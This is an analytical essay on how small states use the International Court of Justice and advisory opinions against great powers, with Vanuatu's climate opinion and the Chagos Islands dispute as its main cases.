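The fifth step distinguishes who has the duty to comply from who is owed it. The article compares the duty to a promise to wash the dishes. Only the person who promised has to wash them, but the promise may be owed to the whole family. Similarly, Article 59 of the Statute limits who is bound by a judgment but does not specify to whom they owe compliance. The argument covers judgments and provisional measures, but not advisory opinions, which can identify duties owed to all but do not settle a dispute between states.

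Readers who doubt that such a duty follows from the ban on war can accept a narrower version based on treaties. All UN members have joined the Charter and the Statute, which serve a shared interest in peace, so each member owes compliance to the rest. The two versions lead to nearly the same result in practice.

The third step is the most doubtful. The UN Charter lets states choose among negotiation, mediation, arbitration and other methods, and fewer than half of states have accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. If the Court were the necessary substitute for war, it would be odd to let states decline to use it. The article acknowledges other mechanisms but argues that the Court has a unique place now that states have created it.

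The sixth step, that uninjured states may take countermeasures, is also unsettled. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, left the question open in 2001. States have taken such countermeasures more often since then, especially against Russia, and several scholars now accept the right to do so. Opponents can also point out that the UN Charter assigns enforcement to the Security Council. Garay and colleagues reply that Article 94 says only that the Council "may" act, which does not exclude others, and that the winning state can already take countermeasures, so the Council cannot be the only enforcer.

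A more serious difficulty is that the article is inconsistent about how strong the response should be. When it sets out the theory, it calls the injury to the Court "significant" and says that countermeasures should be strong enough to bring the offender back into compliance. When it answers the objection that the theory would unleash chaos, it describes the injury to other states as relatively mild and the permitted response as modest. Modest measures would avoid chaos but would do little to make the United States or China comply.

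The article raises the most relevant objection under the heading "asymmetric power". Every state would have the right to take countermeasures, but powerful states are the ones able to use it, so the theory might give them a respectable reason to punish weaker ones. Garay and colleagues reply that weak states can act together and that imperfect enforcement is better than none.

A hypothetical example shows why small states find it hard to act together against a great power. Suppose fifty small states each do a fifth of their trade with a great power, while each accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the great power's trade. If all fifty stop trading with it, it loses a tenth of its trade and each of them loses a fifth. If only one stops, that state still loses a fifth of its trade, but the great power loses only 0.2 per cent. Each government therefore prefers to let the others go first. The great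 power can also retaliate against the first to act. China restricted imports from Australia in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and from Lithuania in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

The measures against Russia come closest to what the article describes. Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it in the European Union. They began in February 2022, more than two weeks before the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, so the order cannot have prompted the decision. Although the coalition included most of the world's richest economies, the EU chose in December 2025 to borrow money for Ukraine on its own account instead of lending against the frozen assets, largely because Belgium, where most of them are held, feared legal and financial retaliation.

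The article's examples concerning Israel are smaller, such as Britain's suspension of thirty arms export licences, Spain's cancellation of an ammunition purchase and Namibia's refusal to let a ship carrying arms dock. States can usually take such measures without invoking a right to countermeasures. These measures were also easier to take against Israel than they would have been against the United States, its main arms supplier.

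The second answer, that more enforcement is better than less, is right for a weak state whose opponent is also fairly weak. The Gambia might well gain if other governments could lawfully pressure Myanmar to obey the Court. But if states enforce judgments mainly against countries they can offend without much risk, applying the theory would widen the gap between what the Court can do to Myanmar and what it can do to a permanent member of the Security Council. Great powers that ignore the Court themselves could also pressure a weak state that loses a case.

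States could avoid much of this problem by refusing to elect candidates to the Court from countries that defy it, as Garay and colleagues suggest. The ballot is secret, so voters are difficult to punish, and the veto does not apply. Losing a judge would not force a great power to comply, but voting this way would carry very little risk.

### Retaliation against a court

A great power that objects to a court can also punish the people who work there. The International Criminal Court, which is separate from the International Court of Justice, tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, Russia, China or Israel, but it claims jurisdiction over their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory. This gives weak states an indirect way to expose a great power's officials to prosecution without that power's consent.

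President Donald Trump first imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in 2020, over an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American forces. President Joe Biden lifted them the next year. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza. Trump, back in office, authorised new sanctions in February 2025. By the end of that year they covered the chief prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and eight of the court's eighteen judges. The judges came from Benin, Canada, France, Georgia, Mongolia, Peru, Slovenia and Uganda.

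The sanctions freeze any property these officials have in the United States, bar them from entering the country and forbid Americans to provide them with services. The effects extend well beyond the United States, because banks and technology companies around the world depend on American business. The French judge Nicolas Guillou has described losing access to online services and ordinary banking in Europe. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

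Russia also opened criminal cases against ICC officials after the court issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023. In December 2025, a Moscow court convicted the ICC's chief prosecutor and eight judges in their absence. Officials can avoid Russia much more easily than they can avoid the effects of US sanctions on dollar transactions.

By the end of 2025 the United States had not imposed such sanctions on judges of the International Court of Justice, though they use the same banks as the sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court. States that support the criminal court had done little to shield its staff. Seventy-nine of them issued a joint statement in the court's defence in February 2025. The European Union has a law that can forbid European companies to obey another country's sanctions. Slovenia asked the EU to apply it after a Slovenian judge was sanctioned,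 but the EU had not done so by the end of the year.

The sanctions have not made the court withdraw the warrants. In December 2025 its appeals judges rejected another Israeli challenge to the investigation. Three days later the United States sanctioned two of the judges who had voted with the majority.

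## Advisory opinions as a way round consent: Vanuatu's climate question

A small island state that wants to sue a large emitter over climate change needs the emitter's consent, and will rarely get it. The two main climate treaties, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, let states accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about them, but only a handful have done so, none of them a great power. Britain's optional clause declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so most island states cannot use it.

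Vanuatu, a South Pacific country of about 330,000 people, instead persuaded the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which has no defendant and so needs no defendant's consent.

### How the Assembly asks

Any UN member can propose that the Assembly request an opinion under Article 96 of the Charter. The Charter does not list such requests among the important questions that need a two-thirds majority, and in practice a simple majority has been enough. The Assembly's 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, slightly less than two thirds, with 38 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a great power that wants to stop a request has to find states willing to vote against it. States that it only persuades to abstain lower the number of votes the sponsors need.

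The Court then checks that the question is a legal one and that it has no compelling reason to refuse. A state may object that the request is really a lawsuit in disguise. The Court's forerunner accepted this objection in 1923, when it declined to give an opinion on a dispute involving Soviet Russia. In 1950 Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania objected to questions about their peace treaties, but the present Court answered that no state can block an opinion, because the opinion goes to the UN body that requested it. In 1975 the Court said it might refuse if answering would get round a state's right not to have its disputes judged without its consent. It has not yet refused a request on that ground, though Britain pressed it to do so over the Chagos Islands.

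The procedure is more like a public consultation than a trial, because no state wins or loses. The Court invites all UN members, and any international organisations that may have something useful to add, to file written statements, comment on each other's statements and speak at a hearing. A great power may stay away, but its absence does not delay the opinion and means that the Court hears mostly from its critics.

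The procedure is still slow. The climate opinion took almost 28 months, partly because small states and their organisations kept asking for more time to prepare. The deadline for written statements moved from October 2023 to March 2024.

### What the question asked

The Court may interpret an unclear question, but it answers the question it is given, so the drafters of a request have considerable influence over the result. Vanuatu and its partners asked first what obligations states have "under international law" to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. They asked the judges to pay particular regard to human rights treaties, the law of the sea and the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, as well as the climate treaties. A question confined to the Paris Agreement would probably have produced a modest list of duties, because the agreement lets each state set its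 own target for emissions.

The second question concerned the legal consequences for states that have caused significant harm to the climate, with respect to small island states and to present and future generations. Without it, the Court could have listed states' duties and not addressed reparation.

Because the request named no country, it was difficult to portray as a disguised lawsuit, and governments that would never have accused China or the United States could support it. But the Court treated the question as a general one. It described the rules under which a court could judge a state's conduct, and declined to say whether any particular state had broken them.

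An advisory opinion is not binding, but it interprets treaties and customary rules that already bind states, so a state that ignores the opinion may still be breaching its legal obligations. The American government distrusts this distinction. Its representative told the Assembly in May 2026 that states were being called on to comply with "so-called obligations" drawn from non-binding conclusions about which governments disagree.

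The objection has some force, because a state may dispute the Court's reading of the law, especially of customary law, which has no agreed text. But it must then defend its own reading against that of the judges who would decide any later case. Governments can also strengthen the Court's reading by endorsing it. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that states which affirm an opinion signal that they accept it as an accurate statement of the law. Judges can then treat that signal as evidence of a customary rule, as they did in the Nicaragua case.

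### From a classroom in Vanuatu to The Hague

In 2011 Palau and the Marshall Islands called for a request to the Court for an advisory opinion on climate change, but they never got it to a vote. Law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu revived the idea in 2019. They founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and lobbied their own governments, then governments outside the region.

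Vanuatu's government adopted the proposal in 2021 and gathered a core group of states to draft and promote it. The group's membership has changed but has always extended well beyond the Pacific. *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Government of Vanuatu, 2026) lists twelve partners at the time of the latest vote, among them Colombia, Kenya, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Singapore.

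On 29 March 2023 the Assembly adopted the request without a vote. The request had 132 sponsors, well over half the membership, so an opponent who demanded a vote would only have put its own isolation on record. The United States had reservations and said that diplomacy was the better way to deal with the problem, but it did not call for a vote. The Court later cited the number of sponsors and the absence of a vote as signs that UN members wanted an answer.

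The proceedings drew more participants than any before them at the Court. Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, counts 98 states and 13 international organisations. Ninety-six states spoke at the hearings, some before the Court for the first time. All five permanent members of the Security Council filed written statements, as did the oil exporters' organisation, OPEC. The United States had walked out of the Nicaragua case and China had boycotted the South China Sea arbitration, but taking part was much easier here because no state could lose a binding judgment. Staying away would also have left the small islands' arguments unanswered.

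The judges also met a group of scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The hearings opened on 2 December 2024 with Vanuatu, whose speakers included Cynthia Houniuhi of the students' organisation.

### What the Court held

The Court delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025. All fourteen judges who sat, including those from China, France, India and the United States, agreed on every point. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in almost eighty years. Every judge from a nuclear-armed state had sided with Britain in the Marshall Islands' case against it, but they did not divide by nationality on climate, so national loyalty does not always predict votes when great powers have a lot to lose.

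Unanimity was easier to reach because the conclusions were general. Eleven of the fourteen judges attached separate opinions or declarations of their own.

#### Which law applies

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), some high emitters had argued that the climate treaties take precedence over other law in determining states' obligations and the consequences of breaking them. The Court disagreed, finding that the treaties apply alongside customary law, human rights law and the law of the sea, and that nothing in them excludes the ordinary rules on reparation.

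Great powers have most reason to dislike the holding that states have climate duties under customary law, because they cannot withdraw from customary law as they can from a treaty. A state outside the climate treaties may still satisfy these duties by cooperating with the treaty parties in an equivalent way, but it has the burden of showing that its policies are sufficient.

#### The duty to prevent harm

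Customary law requires each state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to the climate. This is a duty of conduct, so a state breaches it only by failing to take the measures within its power, whether or not the planet warms. The standard is due diligence, which the Court called stringent, and it is higher for rich and technically capable states than for poor ones.

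A government cannot avoid responsibility on the ground that private companies do most of the emitting, since it has a duty to regulate them. In a passage that campaigners often quote, the Court said that producing fossil fuels, consuming them, licensing exploration or subsidising the industry "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The word "may" is important, because the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the official text, also specifies that emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. A state acts unlawfully when it fails to meet its duty to protect the climate from those emissions.

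#### The 1.5°C goal

The parties to the Paris Agreement promised to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court treated 1.5°C as the main goal they have since agreed on. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* notes that the Court did not regard even that much warming as safe.

States must prepare national climate plans and have only limited discretion over their content. Together, the plans must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. This restricts governments that had regarded their targets as entirely their own choice. But this collective requirement is hard to apply to any single plan, because someone would first have to decide how much each country should contribute, and the Court supplied no formula for that. Russia has since told the Assembly that 1.5°C is an ambitious political goal and in no way a legally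 binding threshold.

#### Responsibility and reparation

A state that breaches any of these duties commits a wrongful act and must stop. It may also have to make full reparation and promise not to repeat the breach. Reparation could mean rebuilding infrastructure, restoring ecosystems, paying compensation or making a formal apology.

The duties are owed to all states, so a state that has not been injured may demand that another comply with them and may claim reparation on behalf of the victims, as The Gambia did for the Rohingya.

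Several participants had argued that nobody could be held responsible for a problem with so many causes. The Court replied that scientists can calculate each country's share of past and present emissions, and that an injured state may pursue one wrongdoer without suing all the others. The injured state can show that another state broke the law without proving damage. Damage and its link to the breach become relevant only when the injured state asks for reparation.

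#### Lost territory

The Court held that a state that has properly published its maritime limits does not have to redraw them as the sea rises. This is the most immediately useful part of the opinion for low-lying islands, because a retreating shoreline might otherwise have shrunk the zone in which they control fishing and the seabed. The Court relied partly on the practice of states, including a 2021 declaration by Pacific governments that dozens of African and Caribbean countries later supported.

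The judges were more guarded about what happens if an entire country disappears. Lawyers usually say a state must have a territory and a population. The Court said in a single sentence that, once a state exists, losing one of these elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood", but it did not say when it would.

### What the Court left open

The opinion gives an injured state a test for compensation but no way to calculate the amount. The claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, which the Court divided into two steps. The claimant first shows that climate change caused a particular event or trend, which science can often establish. It then shows how much of the damage is attributable to a particular state, which a court must decide case by case.

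An invented example shows how much depends on that second step. Suppose a cyclone does $600 million of damage to an island country, and scientists attribute a quarter of it, $150 million, to climate change. The country sues a state that has produced 20 per cent of all human greenhouse gas emissions. Dividing the $150 million in proportion to emissions would make that state liable for $30 million. But emitting is not unlawful in itself. If only a tenth of the state's emissions resulted from a failure of due diligence, its share would be $3 million. A court might award even less if it ignored emissions from before the duty to prevent climate harm arose. It could award far more if it held each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss.

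The Court did not choose among these methods. It also declined to determine when the duties began, although that date may decide whether the early industrial countries owe anything for the coal they burned in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It said that a court unsure of the exact damage may, in exceptional cases, award a lump sum, as it had done when it ordered Uganda to compensate the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

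A commentary published by Columbia Law School credits the judges with a careful balance that avoids provoking states, but criticizes the opinion's abstract principles for obscuring the most contested issues. A more specific opinion would have been more useful to claimants, but it would probably also have divided the judges and given large emitters a stronger argument that the Court was trying a lawsuit they had not agreed to.

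### The Assembly's vote of May 2026

An opinion goes back to the body that asked for it, and Vanuatu wanted the Assembly to do more than take note of this one. Early in 2026, Vanuatu circulated a draft resolution to endorse the opinion and follow it up.

The United States tried to stop the draft before it came to a vote. In February the Associated Press reported that the State Department had told every American embassy and consulate to urge other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the text, which "could pose a major threat to US industry", according to the agency's account in Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026).

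Vanuatu refused to withdraw the draft but made concessions during eleven rounds of consultations. The largest was dropping an international register of damage, which would have recorded evidence and claims for losses from climate change. Europe set up a similar register for Ukraine in 2023 as a first step towards compensation. The climate register would not have paid claimants, but they could have used its records later. Vanuatu thus gained support by giving up the part of the text most likely to cost large emitters money.

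Opponents then proposed four amendments on the floor. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who work for a youth group that campaigned for the resolution, describe the amendments in detail.

| Proposed amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Replace obligations "as identified by the Court" with a request to consider its views "as appropriate" (Saudi Arabia) | 34 | 97 |
| Add provisions on climate finance (Algeria, for a group of mainly oil and gas producers) | 53 | 91 |
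| Change the wording on 1.5°C and the move away from fossil fuels | 53 | 91 |
| Delete the follow-up debate (Kuwait) | 33 | 100 |

The finance and fossil fuel amendments have the same vote totals because the Assembly voted on them together. Vanuatu had moved to put all four amendments to a single vote, and its motion passed by 92 to 56. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait withdrew their amendments to keep them out of the package, reintroduced them afterwards and lost each in a separate vote.

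The finance amendment was the one that might have split Vanuatu's coalition. Egypt, India and Pakistan argued that it was unfair to press developing countries about their obligations without mentioning the money rich countries had promised them. Even Shetye and colleagues concede that this argument had political force. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose members need climate finance more than almost anyone, nevertheless opposed the amendment. Palau explained that the alliance did not renegotiate the Paris Agreement in the Assembly. The islands could also have lost other provisions they wanted if the text had been reopened.

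On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. France sponsored the resolution, so the permanent members of the Security Council did not vote as a bloc. Turkey and Ethiopia, which were due to host the next two annual climate conferences, abstained.

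In the resolution, the Assembly called the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and urged states to comply with the obligations the Court had identified. It asked the Secretary-General to report, during the session that opens in September 2027, on ways to advance compliance, and scheduled a further debate for the following session. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), the text put to the vote, rules out any finding of responsibility in the report, so the Secretary-General can describe how states might comply but cannot name those that have not.

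The Assembly went further than the Court on statehood. The Court had said that a state would "not necessarily" cease to exist if it lost its territory. The Assembly repeated this and then affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise", without the qualification. A resolution can help here, though it cannot reduce emissions, because a country's survival as a state depends largely on whether other governments continue to treat it as one. If the 141 governments that voted for the resolution keep to it, Tuvalu could keep its UN seat and its fishing rights after its land became uninhabitable. This may be the islands' most valuable gain from the campaign, and it requires very little of large emitters.

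Support had nonetheless fallen since 2023. The request had 132 sponsors and passed without a vote, whereas the draft of May 2026 had 64 sponsors when the UN issued it, and 52 members voted against it, abstained or did not vote. The change of government in Washington explains part of the difference, but states also find it easier to support asking a court for an opinion than to accept the opinion it gives.

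### Effects in courts and negotiations

The advisory opinion's clearest measurable effect so far is a Dutch judgment about Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. A court found that the government had done too little to protect the island's residents from climate change and ordered it to act in time, including by paying for adaptation. Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case*, reports that the judges cited the opinion as evidence of an "international consensus" that the state must take timely action. The government has appealed.

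The opinion may not have decided the case. Dutch judges had already ruled against their own government on climate policy in 2019, six years before the Court gave the opinion, when the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions faster in a suit by the environmental group Urgenda. The opinion gave the judges in the later case another authority to cite and perhaps made their judgment easier to defend on appeal.

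The European Court of Human Rights referred to the opinion in October 2025, in a case that Greenpeace's Nordic branch had brought over Norwegian oil exploration, but did not hold that such exploration was incompatible with Norway's obligations. Tabak calls this a missed opportunity.

The opinion may still lead to more litigation. Tabak expects it to encourage more cases about adaptation, which accounted for only 205 of some 2,500 climate cases in a 2025 survey. Tabak also expects claims from people facing deportation to countries that climate change has made dangerous, because the Court held that states must not return anyone to a real risk of irreparable harm to their right to life.

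The results in negotiations have been poor. The annual UN climate conference met in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, less than four months after the opinion. Governments could not agree on a plan to phase out fossil fuels, and their final agreement did not mention fossil fuels. Mexico and Monaco proposed a reference to the opinion. Saudi Arabia called any discussion of it a "red line", and observers heard its delegate say that the meeting might as well be suspended if the subject came up. The final agreement did not mention the opinion, though a separate declaration by countries that favour moving away from fossil fuels referred to it.

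Tabak attributes this partly to poor preparation. The officials who negotiated in Belém were not the government lawyers who had run the case in The Hague, and many of them, particularly from poorer countries, arrived without a plan for using the opinion. Cuts in American funding had also weakened the charities and research groups that might have briefed them. Better preparation could fix some of that before later conferences, but it would not have removed the Saudi objection. Saudi Arabia lost in the Assembly, where a majority is enough, but the conferences decide by consensus, which lets a few determined states keep a subject out of the text.

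The hostility of the Saudi and American governments is some evidence that the text matters, since they would have had less reason to fight over one they thought worthless. The State Department's reference to a threat to industry suggests that it feared lawsuits. But a government may also resist a text on principle, or to please voters and companies at home, and fear of the text's effects does not show that it has had any yet.

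The largest change among major emitters has been in the opposite direction. President Trump ordered the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, six months before the opinion, so the Court did not cause it. The United States has since rejected the Framework Convention as well. By the Court's reasoning, it still has a customary duty to prevent climate harm and must now show that its policies meet that duty, but no court has jurisdiction to make it do so.

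### The realist critique and the reply

Ferid Belhaj (2026), a former vice-president of the World Bank, makes the sceptical case in *Law as Provocation*, a paper for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. He argues that states act on climate change when it improves their competitive position. China built its solar and battery industries to lead the market, the European Union taxes carbon-heavy imports partly to protect its own manufacturers, and the United States passed clean energy subsidies in 2022 to bring factories home. None of these governments was obeying a court. For states that depend on coal, oil or gas, complying with the opinion would still do more harm than any damage to their reputation from ignoring it.

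Belhaj adds that overreach can do harm. If the Court announces duties that powerful states openly disregard, people may conclude that international law is only rhetoric. Large emitters may also turn from universal agreements to small clubs of like-minded countries, where they face fewer legal claims and the islands have no vote.

The first of these arguments is hard to rebut on the evidence so far. The second is more speculative. The United States was leaving the climate regime anyway, and the European carbon tax on imports predates the opinion, so neither shows that the Court drove states away.

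Belhaj still sees uses for the opinion. National courts can draw on it when they interpret domestic law, and governments normally obey their national courts, which is not true of the International Court of Justice. The paper cites climate judgments from Colombia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa in which judges drew on international commitments. Investors and development banks may also take legal risk more seriously. Belhaj compares the opinion's long-term role to that of early condemnations of slavery, colonial rule and apartheid, which looked utopian until political and economic power moved in the same direction.

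That comparison is encouraging but selective, since people remember the condemnations that succeeded. The argument from national courts is stronger, but all five judgments date from 2017 to 2021, before the opinion. They show that judges were already receptive to this kind of reasoning, but cannot show what the opinion has added.

Another limit is that national courts can enforce the opinion only where judges are independent, the government obeys them, and domestic law lets them use international law against it. The Netherlands and Germany meet these conditions, but they were already cutting their emissions. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia do not meet them, and American judges have been unwilling to enforce even the Court's binding judgments without an act of Congress. The pressure therefore falls mainly on medium-sized democracies, which together produce a modest share of the world's emissions.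 A ruling there can still stop a bank or an oil company from financing projects abroad, for instance, but it affects the largest emitters only indirectly.

States could later bring cases directly against some of the great powers. The International Court of Justice held that greenhouse gas emissions can count as pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that complying with the Paris Agreement does not necessarily fulfil a state's duties under the Convention. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had reached a similar conclusion in May 2024, in an advisory opinion requested by a commission of small island states that Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded in 2021. The commission could request the opinion without a vote in the UN General Assembly.

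Unlike the climate treaties, the Convention has the compulsory dispute settlement that the Philippines used against China. Britain, China, France and Russia are parties. An island state might therefore start arbitration against one of them over damage to its reefs and fisheries, and cite both opinions as the correct reading of the law. The arbitrators would still have to accept jurisdiction and settle the questions of cause and amount that the Court left open. China could again refuse to take part, and an island state could not use the Convention to bring the United States to arbitration, because the United States is not a party.

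## An advisory opinion as bargaining power: Mauritius and the Chagos Islands

Vanuatu's climate question named no country. Mauritius, an Indian Ocean state of about 1.3 million people, had earlier used the same procedure against a single great power, Britain, to try to gain the Chagos Islands, an archipelago south of the Maldives that Britain governs. The largest island, Diego Garcia, has a military base that the United States uses far more than Britain does. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritius as sovereign over all the islands, although no court had ordered it to. By late November 2026 Britain had not ratified the treaty, because President Trump had turned against it.

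### Detachment and expulsion

Britain took Mauritius and the Chagos Islands from France in 1814 and ran them as one colony. By 1965 Mauritius was moving towards independence, and Britain and the United States wanted a base in the archipelago. Before the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, met the colony's leader, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, an official advised Wilson to "frighten him with hope". The aim was to make Ramgoolam hope for independence and fear that he would not get it if he held on to the islands. Mauritian ministers agreed to give up the islands for £3 million and a promise that Britain would return them once it no longer needed them for defence. Britain made the islands a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory (BIOT), and Mauritius became independent without them in 1968.

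In 1966 Britain agreed to make the territory available to the United States for fifty years, and the two governments later extended the arrangement to 2036. To clear the way for the base, Britain evicted as many as 2,000 people, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Britain left most of them in Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many fell into poverty.

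### Choosing the forum

Britain had excluded disputes with Commonwealth countries from the Court's jurisdiction, so Mauritius could not sue it there over the islands. Mauritius therefore looked for bodies that could each decide part of the dispute, and used the result from each at the next. Hioureas (2026), a lawyer whose colleagues worked on the case, describes this sequence in *Small Nations and the Role of International Law*.

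Mauritius began by challenging a marine reserve that Britain declared around the islands in April 2010, which banned commercial fishing there. It brought the case that year under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, using the same kind of arbitration that the Philippines later used against China. In March 2015 the arbitrators ruled that Britain had broken the Convention by failing to give due regard to Mauritian rights. They also held that Britain's promise to return the islands was legally binding. A majority of three to two declined to decide who owned the islands, on the ground that the question fell outside the Convention. But the ruling established that Britain owed Mauritius legal duties over the islands, and the two dissenters criticised Britain's detachment of the islands from Mauritius in 1965.

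Mauritius next asked the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The proposed questions were whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius, and what followed if it had not. Asking who owned the islands would have looked like an ordinary territorial dispute, which Britain had not agreed to litigate. The Assembly had dealt with decolonisation since the 1950s, and African governments that might have stayed out of a boundary dispute cared strongly about colonial rule. On 22 June 2017 the Assembly adopted the request by 94 votes to 15. Sixty-five states abstained, including most members of the European Union.

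Britain urged the Court to refuse to give an opinion, arguing that the question was a bilateral dispute in another form. The Court replied that it was helping the Assembly with decolonisation, even if its opinion touched on a dispute between two states. Joan Donoghue, the American judge, dissented because she thought the opinion would get round Britain's lack of consent. Her objection is stronger here than it would have been in the climate case, because the Chagos question concerned one administering power and one territory, and any full answer would settle which state was right.

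The Court delivered its opinion on 25 February 2019. It found, by thirteen votes to one, that the decolonisation of Mauritius had not been lawfully completed, because the consent of ministers in a colony under British authority was not a free expression of the people's will. It said Britain had to end its administration "as rapidly as possible" and all UN members had to cooperate in completing the decolonisation.

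Mauritius took the opinion back to the Assembly, which on 22 May 2019 gave Britain six months to leave.

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the opinion, June 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 |
| Resolution on the opinion, May 2019 | 116 | 6 | 56 |

Only Australia, Hungary, Israel, the Maldives and the United States voted with Britain in the second vote. Some governments that had been unwilling to question Britain's title to the islands in 2017 now endorsed a court opinion that did so. Britain let the November 2019 deadline for withdrawal pass and pointed out, correctly, that neither the opinion nor the resolution was binding.

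### The boundary case

The Maldives had voted with Britain partly because it had a sea boundary to settle. Mauritius and the Maldives are so far apart that their maritime zones overlap only if the Chagos Islands belong to Mauritius. In 2019 Mauritius took the boundary dispute to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Maldives objected that the chamber could not draw the boundary without first ruling on Britain's claim to the islands, and could not rule on that claim in Britain's absence.

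The chamber rejected the objection in January 2021, although the same rule had defeated Portugal in the East Timor case. It reasoned that the Court had already answered the question of sovereignty, so there was no longer a live dispute that required Britain's presence. It said that findings in advisory opinions "carry no less weight and authority than those in judgments", since the same judges reach them with the same care. The chamber drew the boundary in April 2023.

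Lawyers who take consent seriously have good reason to object to this reasoning, because Britain never agreed to let the Court decide its title to the islands. The Court said it was not settling a bilateral dispute, yet two years later another tribunal treated the dispute as settled. That tribunal's ruling bound only Mauritius and the Maldives, but it relied on a non-binding opinion to reach a binding judgment, and other tribunals could do the same.

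### What the opinion cost Britain elsewhere

The British government gives the fullest account of the consequences. The foreign ministry's (FCDO) *Explanatory Memorandum* to Parliament on the 2025 treaty accepts that the opinion and the resolution were not binding but says they had a "meaningful real-world impact". It lists the boundary ruling and difficulties in three international organisations. Hioureas adds smaller steps that Mauritius took itself.

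| Where | What happened |
|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | In 2021 it recognised Mauritius as the authority for the islands' international post, and refused mail bearing BIOT stamps. |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation | Challenges to British sovereignty caused procedural problems. |
| Indian Ocean Tuna Commission | Members routinely disputed Britain's right to speak for the islands, and officials feared that a dispute there could reach the Court. |
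| UN treaty office | Mauritius gave notice that treaties Britain had extended to BIOT no longer applied to the islands. |
| Google and Apple | At Mauritius's request, they removed the name BIOT from their maps. |

None of this could close the base on Diego Garcia. A ban on stamps matters little in a territory with no permanent civilians. In February 2022 Mauritian officials sailed to the outer islands without British permission and raised their flag. Britain let them, but they did not go near Diego Garcia.

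Officials were more worried that Mauritius might next obtain a binding judgment. They thought it had several ways to do so, and that a judgment could disrupt the base's secure communications and overflight clearances. Contractors might charge more or stay away, and investment would fall. A base depends on many outside suppliers and regulators, and a company or agency that had ignored an advisory opinion might find it harder to ignore a judgment.

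The FCDO memorandum says little about how Mauritius would have obtained a binding judgment. The Commonwealth exclusion prevented it from suing Britain at the Court. The 2015 arbitrators had refused to rule on sovereignty, and Britain has excluded disputes over military activities from compulsory settlement under the Convention. Mauritius might have brought another case about fishing or the environment and argued, as it had successfully done against the Maldives, that its sovereignty was no longer in question. That could well have worked, but a tribunal might have found that a case against Britain itself was a sovereignty dispute. Even a favourable judgment on fishing or the environment would have been several steps short of one that stopped aircraft landing.

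### The treaty of May 2025

During 2021 and 2022 Britain tried to talk Mauritius out of further litigation and failed. In November 2022 it opened negotiations on sovereignty. A Conservative government held eleven rounds of talks, and its Labour successor held two more before the two countries announced an agreement in October 2024. They signed the treaty on 22 May 2025, after the Trump administration confirmed in writing that it supported the text.

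Under the treaty, Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago and authorises Britain to exercise Mauritius's rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years. Britain and the United States keep full control of military operations. If they attack a third country directly from the base, Britain must inform Mauritius promptly but does not have to ask first. Mauritius needs British agreement before it lets other countries' forces into the archipelago, and it cannot build on the outer islands over a sustained British security objection. It may end the treaty only if Britain fails to pay, or if Mauritius is attacked or threatened with attack by Britain or from the base. It also gives up all other claims relating to the islands.

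Britain would pay £165 million a year for three years, then £120 million a year for the next ten, after which the annual payment would rise with inflation. It would also provide £45 million a year in development grants for 25 years and make a single £40 million payment into a trust fund for the islanders.

Politicians have quoted very different totals for the same payments. The government's figure is £3.4 billion, which discounts later payments, so that a pound paid decades from now counts for much less than a pound today. The average of £101 million a year in 2025 prices comes to about £10 billion over 99 years. Conservatives quote £35 billion, which is roughly the cash total with expected inflation included. The £10 billion figure is probably the easiest to interpret, since it leaves out both inflation and discounting.

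### Whether the law moved Britain

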